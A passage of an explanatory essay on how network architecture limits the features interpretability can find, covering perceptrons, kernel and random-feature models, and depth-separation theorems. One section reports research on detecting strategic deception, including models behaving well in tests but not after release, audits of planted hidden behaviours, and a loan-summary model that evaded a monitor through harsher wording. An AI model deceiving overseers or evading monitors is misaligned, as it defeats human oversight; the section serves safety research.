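# Which neural network architectures can represent the features that interpretability looks for

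## What must a network contain before there is a feature to inspect?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Researchers in its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the intermediate steps of a computation and hope to recognise concepts, plans or goals among them. Whether a network contains these depends partly on its architecture, the arrangement of its parts before training. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were already studying which functions particular networks could and could not represent, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the field's forerunners.

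### A small network

A neural network uses a series of arithmetic steps to turn numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "car". Many small units, or neurons, do this arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer.

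Suppose an earlier program has reduced a photograph to three numbers, each 0 or 1: x₁ for a dark disc at the lower left, x₂ for a dark disc at the lower right, and x₃ for glass above them. Unit A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 when both discs are present and 0 otherwise. Unit B copies x₃. The output is A + B − 1.5, and a positive output means "car". With both discs and the glass, the output is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "car". If one disc is removed, A falls to 0 and the output falls to −0.5. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass.

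In a real network nobody picks the weights by hand. Training does it: an algorithm, gradient descent, compares the network's answers with the labels on many photographs and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. The labels cover only the final answer. No label specifies what A should stand for, and for that reason A is a hidden unit; anyone who wants to know its job has to work it out afterwards. (A network without hidden units could handle this toy case too, using x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5. There are other cases that it could not.)

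In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared the situation to a program full of lines such as "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???". A CNN, or convolutional network, applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The toy example above is fairly close to what one of these networks does. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found a neuron in one of its later middle layers that responds to cars. The neuron's weights favour wheels at the bottom of the image patch it covers and windows at the top.

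### A transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then updates these vectors in two steps.

The first step, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, an attention head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. In the sentence "The wheel came off, so she replaced it," the head compares the query at "it" with the keys of the tokens up to that point and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector at "it". If "wheel" received most of the weight, that vector now also contains information about the wheel. The second step processes each position separately with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small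 feedforward network with one hidden layer, much like the car example but far wider.

Both steps add their output to the vector. In symbols, h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so each new token requires one forward pass.

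In this design, ReLU or a similar function acts on each hidden unit of an MLP separately, which makes the individual units special. No such function acts on the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that scrambling the coordinates of such a space and undoing the scrambling in the weights that follow leaves the model's computation unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the 317th number in the residual stream to mean anything by itself, though combinations of numbers may.

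### Three meanings of "feature"

Whether InceptionV1 has a wheel feature depends on which of three meanings of "feature" is intended. A feature can be a human concept, such as "wheel", that some part of the network tracks. It can also be a direction in activation space. A layer's d activations form a point in d-dimensional space, and a fixed set of d weights defines a direction in that space. The weighted sum of the activations gives the strength of the feature on a given input. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight falls on one coordinate. Finally, a feature can be a quantity that the network computes and uses in later computation, whether or not anybody has a word for it.

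In practice, something can be a feature in one of these senses but not in another. Olah and Cammarata's group found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. These neurons seem to help locate the edges of objects against a blurred background, and few people would have thought of the concept beforehand. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so a single unit doesn't always represent a single concept.

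*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists more uses of the word "feature", including the nodes of a circuit (connected parts that together carry out a computation), and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that for networks that carry a state forward in time, the thing to explain may be a trajectory through the space of possible states.

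Researchers have struggled to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that the protein-folding program AlphaFold might discover until chemists understood it too. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

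To compare architectures, it is enough to define a feature more loosely, as a property of the input or of the computation that a network's activations encode and that later computation may use. Barez and colleagues require causal relevance, so they would not count a property that the activations encode but that affects nothing. The looser definition includes such properties as features that the network encodes but does not use, which is helpful because they come up often in discussions of interpretability.

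### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for wheels, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled photographs through the classifier and records the activations h of one layer for each. She then fits a formula such as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the result approximates the probability that the photograph shows a wheel. The fitting changes only w and b, and the classifier stays fixed. If the probe does well on photographs not used in the fitting, the layer carries information about wheels, and w is a candidate for the wheel direction. However, the researcher must choose the property in advance, and the result is only a correlation, so the classifier may not use the information that the probe picks up.

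A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the first network's activations h from a few active entries of a large dictionary. A basic version computes f = ReLU(Wh + b), a list with many more entries than h, and then an approximation ĥ = Df + c. Training lowers the reconstruction error |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the total activity in f, so that most entries are zero on any given input. Each column of D is a direction that researchers can examine. The dictionary has to be large because networks appear to store more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions (superposition). Researchers name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it, but the name remains a guess and can be wrong, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates.

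To test a feature by intervention, a researcher changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If v is the supposed wheel direction, scaled to length one, the researcher can replace h with h − (v·h)v, which removes only the wheel component, and let the forward pass continue. The score for "car" should then fall, and the score for "teapot" should hardly change. Researchers can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests by altering one direction in its residual stream, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model encodes refusal only there. The philosopher's version of the test, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* takes from Freiesleben, requires both that the part be active when the concept appears in the input and that changing the part change the role the concept plays in the prediction.

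### Computable, learned, readable, used

Asking whether a classifier that sorts photographs into "car" and "not car" has a wheel feature involves four questions: can the architecture compute one, did training produce it, can a given tool recover it, and does the output depend on it?

A model with a single trained layer over raw pixels cannot detect a wheel that might appear anywhere in the picture, because it gives each pixel a fixed weight regardless of the neighbouring pixels. A network with enough layers of the right kind can compute a wheel feature, but training may never produce it. Suppose that every car in the training photographs stands on asphalt and nothing else does. The network can then identify cars from the asphalt alone, so gradient descent has no error left to reduce by building a wheel detector. Olah and colleagues report wheel detectors in InceptionV1, but they also describe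 a sceptical literature that finds image networks relying mainly on texture and local structure, which makes this scenario more plausible.

Even if training did produce the feature, a tool can still miss it. In the layer after InceptionV1's car neuron, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Someone who inspected that later layer one neuron at a time would label these neurons as dog detectors and miss the car feature. A probe that reads the whole layer might find it easily, so whether a feature is readable depends on the tool.

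A feature that a probe can read may have no effect on the network's output. If the developers had started with a network that had already learned to recognise wheels for another task, and then retrained it on the asphalt photographs, the wheel information could well have survived in its activations. A probe would detect it with good accuracy, but deleting it would leave the car score unchanged because the score would depend on asphalt.

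The evidence covers all four conditions for some features, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah's group worked out from the weights how the detectors find curves, and traced the later neurons that use the result. They then built a replacement by setting all its weights by hand, and it behaved in much the same way.

Only some of the four conditions are prerequisites for others. A feature has to be computable and learned before the output can depend on it, but it does not have to be readable. For example, a wheel detector can determine the network's output in every case even if the researcher's tool does not detect it.

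### When the search finds nothing

An overlooked feature in a language model could be a plan to deceive, which is more serious than missing a feature in a car classifier. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A system capable of this might behave well in safety tests and differently after release, so many researchers want to examine its internal computation. A deceptive model can write whatever its examiners hope to read, but faking that computation seems much harder.

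Nanda used to accept that argument as a reason to expect highly reliable safeguards from interpretability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post written in a personal capacity, he no longer accepts it, partly because of a problem with negative results: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Yet Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks for which researchers most need mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The need seems real, but meeting it requires a tool that would probably have found the capability if it were there.

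Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance a model has a hidden plan, and that a tool for finding such plans never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 99% of them, a negative result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If it finds half, the chance is still about 5%. If it finds a fifth, the chance is about 8%, so the examiner has learned very little.

Measured success rates are closer to those of the weaker tools in that example. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, and counted an AI investigator as successful if any of its ten predictions described the behaviour correctly. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and the groups differed in how the models had been trained. Tools that read activations helped on some models, but the best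 tools used only the models' inputs and outputs. These rates may not apply to behaviours that nobody planted, a concern that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises about all tests of this kind.

No one can yet measure how often a detector catches deception that arises on its own, because, Smith and colleagues argue, there are too few examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic. They discuss a model trained by trial and reward to summarise loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised by a monitor for mentioning nationality explicitly. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. Given how narrow the training was, Smith and colleagues think the model more likely acquired a reflex for harsher wording than a plan to conceal what it was doing. If they are right, a detector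 of deceptive plans would be correct not to flag this model, even though its summaries mislead.

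## What can a single-layer learner not represent?

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, is about the simplest network that learns to sort patterns from examples. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

A perceptron has no hidden units, and training changes only its weights and threshold. Unusually, training is guaranteed to find a setting of the weights that solves the problem if one exists, so a perceptron that keeps failing however long it trains cannot compute a solution. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, remarked that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on which problems have such a setting, and they set out to determine which do.

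### Exactly one disc

Go back to the photographs in which x₁ stands for a dark disc at the lower left and x₂ for one at the lower right. Suppose the task is to answer "yes" when exactly one disc is present. Logicians call this function exclusive or, XOR for short. A perceptron with weights a and b would have to satisfy four conditions:

- no disc: 0 ≤ θ
- left disc only: a > θ
- right disc only: b > θ
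- both discs: a + b ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works. (Minsky and Papert's version of the proof concerns the opposite function, "both or neither", and reverses the inequalities.)

Adding one hidden unit solves this problem. Let A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the unit from the car example that equals 1 when both discs are present. If the output is x₁ + x₂ − 2A, its values for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of one half separates them correctly.

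The labels in this task cover only "exactly one disc", but this network contains a unit, A, for "both discs". A researcher could find A and test it by intervention. Holding it at zero raises the output for two discs from 0 to 2, which turns a correct "no" into a wrong "yes", and doesn't change the output in the other three cases. Other networks solve XOR with different hidden units, such as one for "left but not right" and one for "right but not left". The perceptron has no counterpart to any of these units, because it computes only w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and their sum, which is its output.

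### How many inputs must a feature see?

A perceptron that receives A as a third input can compute XOR, so the limitation depends on which features it is given before training. Minsky and Papert measured how complex those features have to be. They considered black-and-white figures on a grid of n points and let a perceptron take a weighted sum of any number of fixed features. The order of a property is the smallest k for which such a sum can decide whether a figure has the property when each feature depends on at most k points.

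"At least ten points are dark" has order 1, because counting needs only one point at a time. XOR has order 2. Convexity has order at most 3. Each pair of points has a feature that is active when both points lie in the figure but their midpoint lies outside it, and the figure is convex if none of these features is active.

For a picture of n points, parity (whether the number of dark points is odd) has order n, meaning that at least one feature must depend on every point. To prove this, it is enough to consider features of the form "all the points in this set are dark", which Minsky and Papert call masks. Parity depends only on how many points are dark, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements of the points and give every mask of the same size the same weight. If m points are dark, the number of active masks of size j is the number of ways to choose j points out of m, which is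 a polynomial of degree j in m. The weighted sum is therefore a polynomial in m whose degree is at most the size of the largest mask. To represent parity, this polynomial must be positive for every odd m from 0 to n and at or below zero for every even m, which requires a degree of at least n. XOR is the case n = 2, where a straight line fails because the sum must rise between m = 0 and m = 1 and fall between m = 1 and m = 2.

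With all 2ⁿ masks available, a weighted sum can express any property whatever, parity included. For three points, parity equals

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃.

The weights double with each step in mask size, and Minsky and Papert prove that such growth is unavoidable if the sum is to keep a fixed gap between odd and even. With only 30 points, the largest weight in the formula is more than 500 million times the smallest. Storing the weights would take more room than storing a list of all the even figures, so such a machine has no advantage over a lookup table.

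Connectedness is a less artificial property than parity, but it raises the same difficulty. Suppose a grid has an odd number of rows, with every odd-numbered row filled in and some dark squares scattered over the rows between. The figure is connected only if each in-between row has at least one dark square. Minsky and Papert show that the order of this test grows without limit as the grid grows, so no fixed k is enough for connectedness in general.

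Their result about "and" matters most for anyone looking for intermediate features. In a picture divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, the property "A has more dark points than C" has order 1, because weights of +1 for points in A and −1 for points in C decide it. "B has more dark points than C" also has order 1. But the order of "A has more than C, and B has more than C" increases without limit with the size of the regions. Bruce and Easdown had to amend the original proof of the general theorem in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (2009). A network with two hidden units, one for each comparison, and an output unit that requires both handles regions of any size. Anyone inspecting this network would find two comparisons that are easy to describe, while a perceptron built on small local features has no similar intermediate features.

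Barez and colleagues note that Minsky and Papert's work contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. But the theorems concern a trained layer on top of fixed features. They do not rule out networks that also learn the features, though researchers lacked a good way to train such networks.

### Hidden units without labels

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that adjusts all the weights in a network so as to shrink the gap between the actual output and the desired one. The difficulty is that no label gives the right value for a hidden unit. Back-propagation gets around it with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a hidden unit with activation h feeds the output units through weights v₁, v₂ and so on, and the error changes at rate δₖ as the input to output unit k rises. Then the error changes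 at rate

v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + …

as h rises. The algorithm uses this number in place of a label and adjusts the weights leading into the hidden unit accordingly. In the XOR network, unit A reaches the output through a weight of −2. If the output for two discs is too high, raising A would reduce the error, so training strengthens A's response to two discs. With more layers, the same calculation runs backwards one layer at a time.

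In a book chapter from the same year, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the three researchers contrasted this with networks that connect input directly to output. They wrote that such networks have no internal representation and "the coding provided by the external world must suffice." Rosenblatt's perceptron had units between its sensors and its output, but training never changed the connections into those units.

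Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 paper, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, gave the demonstration that people still cite. His data described two family trees, one English and one Italian, as triples such as "James has wife Victoria". The lecture *Learning to predict the next word* lists the twelve relationships, which include father, mother, nephew and niece. The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the other person. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as English or as a grandparent.

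A single-layer learner can fail at naming a relative, given a person and a relationship, for the same reason that it fails at XOR. For example, suppose Ann and Dora are cousins whose fathers, Bob and Carl, are brothers. Bob is Ann's father and Dora's uncle, and Carl is Dora's father and Ann's uncle. With one layer of weights, Bob's score minus Carl's is a sum of two terms, one for the person and one for the relationship. This sum must be positive for Ann and "father" and for Dora and "uncle", so the four terms together must be positive. It must be negative for Ann and "uncle" and for Dora and "father", so the same four terms together must also be negative, which is impossible. Counting which names occur together in the training data doesn't help with unseen questions either. The annotations in Fermat's Library's *Learning distributed representations of concepts* explain that the person in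 a test question has appeared in training only with other answers, so the direct correlation favors those answers over the right one.

Hinton's network encoded each person in a layer of six hidden units. After training, one unit distinguished the English family from the Italian, another reflected the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. These features help because the relatives of an English person in these trees are all English, and "father" always leads one generation up, so knowing a person's family and generation rules out most candidates for their father. The case was favourable, since the two trees had the same shape and six units were too few to give each of the two dozen people a unit of their own. It still showed that gradient descent can produce a feature such as "generation" from data that did not state it explicitly.

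### One trained layer on fixed features

The perceptron belongs to a large family of models, many of them in daily use. All of them compute

f(x) = u₁φ₁(x) + u₂φ₂(x) + … + uᵣφᵣ(x),

where somebody fixes the features φ in advance and training sets only the weights u. In an ordinary linear model, the features are the inputs themselves.

A kernel machine compares a new input with every training example. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) gives the standard form, f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ), in which the kernel K is a fixed measure of similarity and each training example has one trained weight. A common choice of K shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between two inputs. Another is the square of their inner product, (x·z)², which expands into a sum over products of pairs of input coordinates. With this kernel, the model can use every mask of one or two points,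 so it can compute XOR.

Random-feature models choose the features φ at random, such as ReLU units with random incoming weights, and train only the weights that come after them. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, trace the idea back to the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron.

Yehudai and Shamir also explain how a network with trainable hidden units can end up in the same family. When a hidden layer is extremely wide, tiny changes in its units add up to a large change in the output. Gradient descent can then fit the data while barely changing any unit's incoming weights, at least for a limited number of steps. Researchers call this lazy training. For any training example, few ReLU units switch between on and off, so the network behaves like a linear model on the random features it had at the start. Several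 proofs that very large networks can learn rely on this effect, including one by Yehudai and Shamir for low-degree polynomials, in which the required network size grows exponentially with the degree. They object that such proofs leave out representation learning, which seems to account for much of the power of modern networks.

A lazily trained network would offer little to interpretability researchers. Its hidden activations barely change during training, so a probe (itself a single-layer learner) that finds some property in them would have found it about as well in the untrained network. Training produces only a set of weights on random features. A kernel machine offers a little more, because its weights attach to training examples and a researcher can look up which examples pushed a prediction one way or the other. In a linear model of loan defaults, the weight on income may be very informative,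 but a person chose income as an input before training. None of these models forms an intermediate concept that its designers did not put there.

### How many fixed features would it take?

An obvious reply is to supply so many features that the right ones are bound to be among them. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, works out what this costs. Let the inputs be strings of d bits, written as −1 and 1, with all strings equally likely. For every subset of the bits there is a parity function, the product of the bits in that subset, which makes 2ᵈ functions in all. Now choose r features, at random or by any other method, without knowing which parity will be the target, and afterwards fit the weights as well as possible. If the expected mean squared error is to be at most ε for every one of the parities, then

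r ≥ (1 − ε) · 2ᵈ.

For 30 bits and an error of 0.1, that is about 966 million features. For comparison, a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.

In the proof, each function is a vector whose squared length is the average of its squared values. The parities have length one and are at right angles to each other. The features span a space of at most r dimensions, and the best fit to a parity is its projection onto that space. The squared lengths of all 2ᵈ projections add up to at most r, so on average a projection captures at most r/2ᵈ of its parity's squared length, and the rest is error. For kernel machines, the number of training examples replaces r, even if the learner chooses the examples, as long as it does so before seeing any labels. If the designer knows that the target involves exactly three of the 30 bits, the same argument requires only 3,654 features, which is feasible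 in practice.

Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) note in *Approximate is Good Enough* that bounds of this strength apply to squared error, not to the share of wrong yes-or-no answers. Proving a comparable bound on that share, for any explicit set of functions, would settle a long-standing question about the size of simple circuits, so such a proof is unlikely soon. The theorem rules out closely approximating every parity, which is slightly weaker than ruling out correct classification.

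*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how another kind of learner can recover an unknown parity from noise-free examples in polynomial time, by solving linear equations modulo 2, so the examples contain the necessary information. But any method that uses the data only through approximate averages needs exponentially many averages or extreme precision. Gradient descent relies largely on such averages, so a network with hidden units may well be able to compute a parity and still not learn it.

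A fairer comparison needs a target that gradient descent can learn, so Yehudai and Shamir used a single ReLU unit with d normally distributed inputs. They proved that for some such unit, a random-feature model with squared error of at most 1/50 must have exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. Kamath and colleagues later proved that the number of features must be exponential in d regardless of the weights. The reasoning resembles the parity proof. About 6d² ReLU units that point in the same direction can add up to a rapidly oscillating wave, and waves in different directions are nearly orthogonal. If a small set of fixed features could approximate every ReLU unit, it could also approximate all of these waves, but there are too many nearly orthogonal waves for a small set to do so.

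The ReLU unit in the theorem is unusual because its incoming weight vector has length d³, so the numbers probably don't carry over to everyday data. There is also a smaller gap, because the existing proofs that gradient descent learns a single unit usually leave out the constant term, which the theorem's unit has. Yehudai and Shamir believe this makes no real difference.

### Kernels that learn features

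Kernel methods need not keep their features fixed. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues invented the recursive feature machine, which inserts a trainable matrix M into the kernel, so that K compares √M·x with √M·z instead of x with z. In the version that *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) sets out, M usually starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The algorithm fits an ordinary kernel machine f, then replaces M with

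(the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training examples)ˢ,

where s is commonly ½, and repeats both steps several times. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the prediction changes with each input. If the prediction depends on only two inputs out of a hundred, the entries of the new M for the other 98 are close to zero, and in the next round the kernel practically ignores differences in them. *xRFM* (2025), which adapts the method to tables of data, likens it to a supervised form of principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions in which data vary.

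Hsu's bound does not cover this procedure, because it assumes the features are chosen without knowledge of the target, and M depends on the labels. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space, the method can find them. The first fit captures mainly the simplest part of such a target, but its gradients already identify the relevant directions, and the update to M amplifies them. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, analysed a simpler, linear version on noisy data. They showed that in every round M stays close to the matrix that unlimited data would produce. The error is of order √(d/n) for d dimensions and n examples, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

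Some kernel methods can therefore learn features. But a recursive feature machine has two trained parts, M and the weights on the examples, so it is not a single-layer learner. It also learns a narrower range of features than a hidden layer can. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes the machine as finding one linear transformation of the input and passing the result to a standard kernel. The machine can learn which directions matter, but the kernel still fixes how they combine. Parity on all n bits, for example, is the product x₁x₂⋯xₙ. Its gradient has entries of 1 or −1 that are uncorrelated across inputs, so even with a perfect fit, the average in the formula for M is the identity matrix, which is the M the algorithm started with.

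It is unsettled how closely these machines imitate real networks. Their update rule copies a pattern that its inventors proposed for the weights of trained networks, but *The Features at Convergence Theorem* offers a different account of those weights. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) presents a machine modified to perform more like neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, which suggests that the standard version performs worse than neural networks on these tasks.

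Researchers can still inspect M, which is shaped by the data. If the inputs are columns such as age and income, the largest entries of M show which columns drive the predictions and which ones act together. If the inputs are raw pixels, a direction in M is a fixed pattern over the whole image, and no such pattern can represent a wheel that may appear anywhere in the image.

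## If one hidden layer can approximate any function, what does depth add?

A single trained hidden layer removes the perceptron's limits, at least in principle. The universal approximation theorem, which Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, credit to Cybenko, Funahashi, Hornik and Barron, concerns sums of the form

v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

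where σ is ReLU or another common activation function. Take any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, however small. Some width N and some choice of weights bring the sum within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

With one input, each ReLU unit bends the output at one point, so a hidden layer can produce any chain of straight segments, and enough short segments can approximate any curve. For x² between 0 and 1, ten units can produce ten segments of equal width that keep the error at or below 0.0025.

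The theorem does not specify how wide the layer must be. Cutting each of 20 inputs into ten segments gives 10²⁰ cells to cover. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the weights, or determine what the hidden units represent. In the x² network, each hidden unit computes only how far x lies beyond a threshold such as 0.3.

### Exact copies

The theorem guarantees only a close approximation. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers exactly, however wide it is. A deeper network can, by comparing numbers in pairs, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) to keep the larger of each pair, and repeating until one number is left. For ten numbers, this takes nine comparisons in four rounds, with one hidden layer per round.

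*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough to reproduce any ReLU network exactly. This disproves a 2021 conjecture by Christoph Hertrich and three colleagues that a network needs at least as many hidden layers as the tournament has rounds. The paper gives two proofs, one of which has also been formalised in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

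For the maximum of n numbers, their more concrete construction adds up n! · 2ⁿ⁻² pieces, about 929 million for ten numbers, and then needs further terms for smaller maxima. Smaller constructions may exist. In the tournament, a researcher could find "the larger of the first two numbers" as an intermediate value. Each piece of the two-layer version compares one weighted sum of the inputs with a total of several small maxima, and a researcher probably wouldn't recognise that as a step towards the answer.

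### Folding a line

The classic example of what depth saves is the tent map,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The tent function T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units can compute it. When its output feeds into a second copy, that copy receives every value from 0 to 1 as x moves from 0 to ½, and the same values in reverse as x moves from ½ to 1. The second copy therefore produces a complete tent on each half, which makes four linear pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies give a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces from 20 units.

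With one hidden layer and one input, w units make at most w + 1 pieces because each unit contributes one bend, so the same sawtooth needs at least 1,023 units. *A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks* (2019) explains that widening a layer adds pieces by summing functions, while stacking layers multiplies pieces by composing functions.

The two networks also contain different features. In the wide one, each unit compares x with its own threshold. In the deep one, the unit that computes ReLU(x − ½) is active on the right half of the line. The corresponding unit in the next layer is active between ¼ and ¾, and those in later layers are active on more and narrower intervals.

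Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that shallow networks of limited size cannot even closely approximate some deep networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a version for ReLU networks where the target function is the tent map composed L² + 2 times. For every sufficiently large L, any network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units has an average error of at least 1/32. For comparison, a constant output of ½ has an average error of ¼.

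The shallower network has too few linear pieces to follow the sawtooth. A layer with w units can multiply the number of pieces by at most w + 1, so the network has at most 2^(L²) pieces, a quarter as many as the sawtooth. Each of the network's pieces is a straight line, so it crosses the height ½ at most once. The sawtooth crosses that height once on each of its pieces, so the network must be on the wrong side of ½ over much of the line.

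Depth's advantage looks smaller if large weights count against a network. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) uses a measure that, for ReLU networks, roughly adds up the products of the absolute weights along all paths from input to output. The paper proves that, with one input, depth can lower this measure by at most a factor of two. For the sawtooth made by composing ten tents, the measure is at least 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, at any depth. The sawtooth's slope is 1,024, so moving x by less than a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. Scaling each tent down to a quarter of its height stops the folding, and each copy then only shrinks the output. A network trained with a penalty on large weights seems unlikely to end up as a sawtooth.

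But folding also helps with much tamer functions. Dmitry Yarotsky showed that

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …,

with each further term bringing in another fold. Ten folds give an error below 0.0000003 from about 30 units, where a network with one hidden layer would need more than 700. With two or more inputs, depth can help even by Nakhleh and Nowak's measure: certain pyramid-shaped functions have a finite cost with two hidden layers and an infinite one with a single hidden layer. Few other examples of this kind are known.

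### One more layer

Eldan and Shamir (2016), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that one extra layer can matter when there are many inputs. The function they approximate depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A small network with two hidden layers can use the first to approximate the square of each coordinate. The sum of these squares is the squared distance, and the second hidden layer then applies the right function to it. A network with one hidden layer could also produce the squared distance as a weighted sum of its units, but it has no second hidden layer to apply the function to that sum. Its error stays above a certain constant unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs, for virtually every activation function in use.

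For a decade nobody could prove a similar exponential gap between, say, three hidden layers and four. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, a paper from August, closed it at every depth. For any number h of hidden layers and any number d ≥ 2 of inputs, he constructs a function that a network with h + 1 hidden layers computes exactly, with a width of at most a constant times d⁴. Any network with only h hidden layers and a width of up to

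2ᵈ / (2dh)

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 100 inputs and h = 2, that covers every width up to about 3 × 10²⁷. The best constant guess has an error of 1/12, so all these networks remove at most half of it.

The construction starts with a single tent function. Each added layer places 2ᵈ small copies of the current function near the corners of a d-dimensional cube, shifted slightly so that no plane cuts through more than d of them. Each unit in the first hidden layer bends its output along one plane, so w units affect at most wd copies. On the other copies, the first layer is linear and can merge with the layer above, which leaves a network with one fewer layer that has to match the previous function. After h repetitions, a linear function has to match a tent, which is impossible. The deeper network can represent the full function because its first layer computes a useful feature,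 the input's position within its copy, regardless of which copy it is in.

Safran's theorem assumes ReLU units and measures error on a specially built distribution of inputs, all at a distance from the origin that grows exponentially with hd³. Rescaling can bring them closer, but only by making the function exponentially steep or the required accuracy exponentially fine. Similar gaps are probably hard to prove for well-behaved functions and inputs, because Vardi and Shamir showed that proving many of them would settle long-open problems about threshold circuits, networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Nobody knows whether a comparable hierarchy holds for threshold circuits.

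A second theorem in the paper avoids the extreme scale but covers only exact computation. It gives a function of d inputs, with moderate slopes on an ordinary cube, that three hidden layers of polynomial width can compute. Two hidden layers need at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d units in the first layer, or nearly 18 million for 30 inputs. Two hidden layers can represent everything exactly, as Brunck and colleagues proved two months later, but they can need exponentially many units to do so.

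In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) describe functions of n bits that a network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes exactly. A network of depth r needs a width of roughly 2^(n/r) to compute the same functions. This bound also depends on perfect accuracy. If the output may be rounded, even to exponentially fine precision, a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can compute the functions.

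### Two networks for parity

These results all concern network size. Networks of similar size that compute the same function can still differ greatly in how they work internally, and parity of eight bits is a convenient example.

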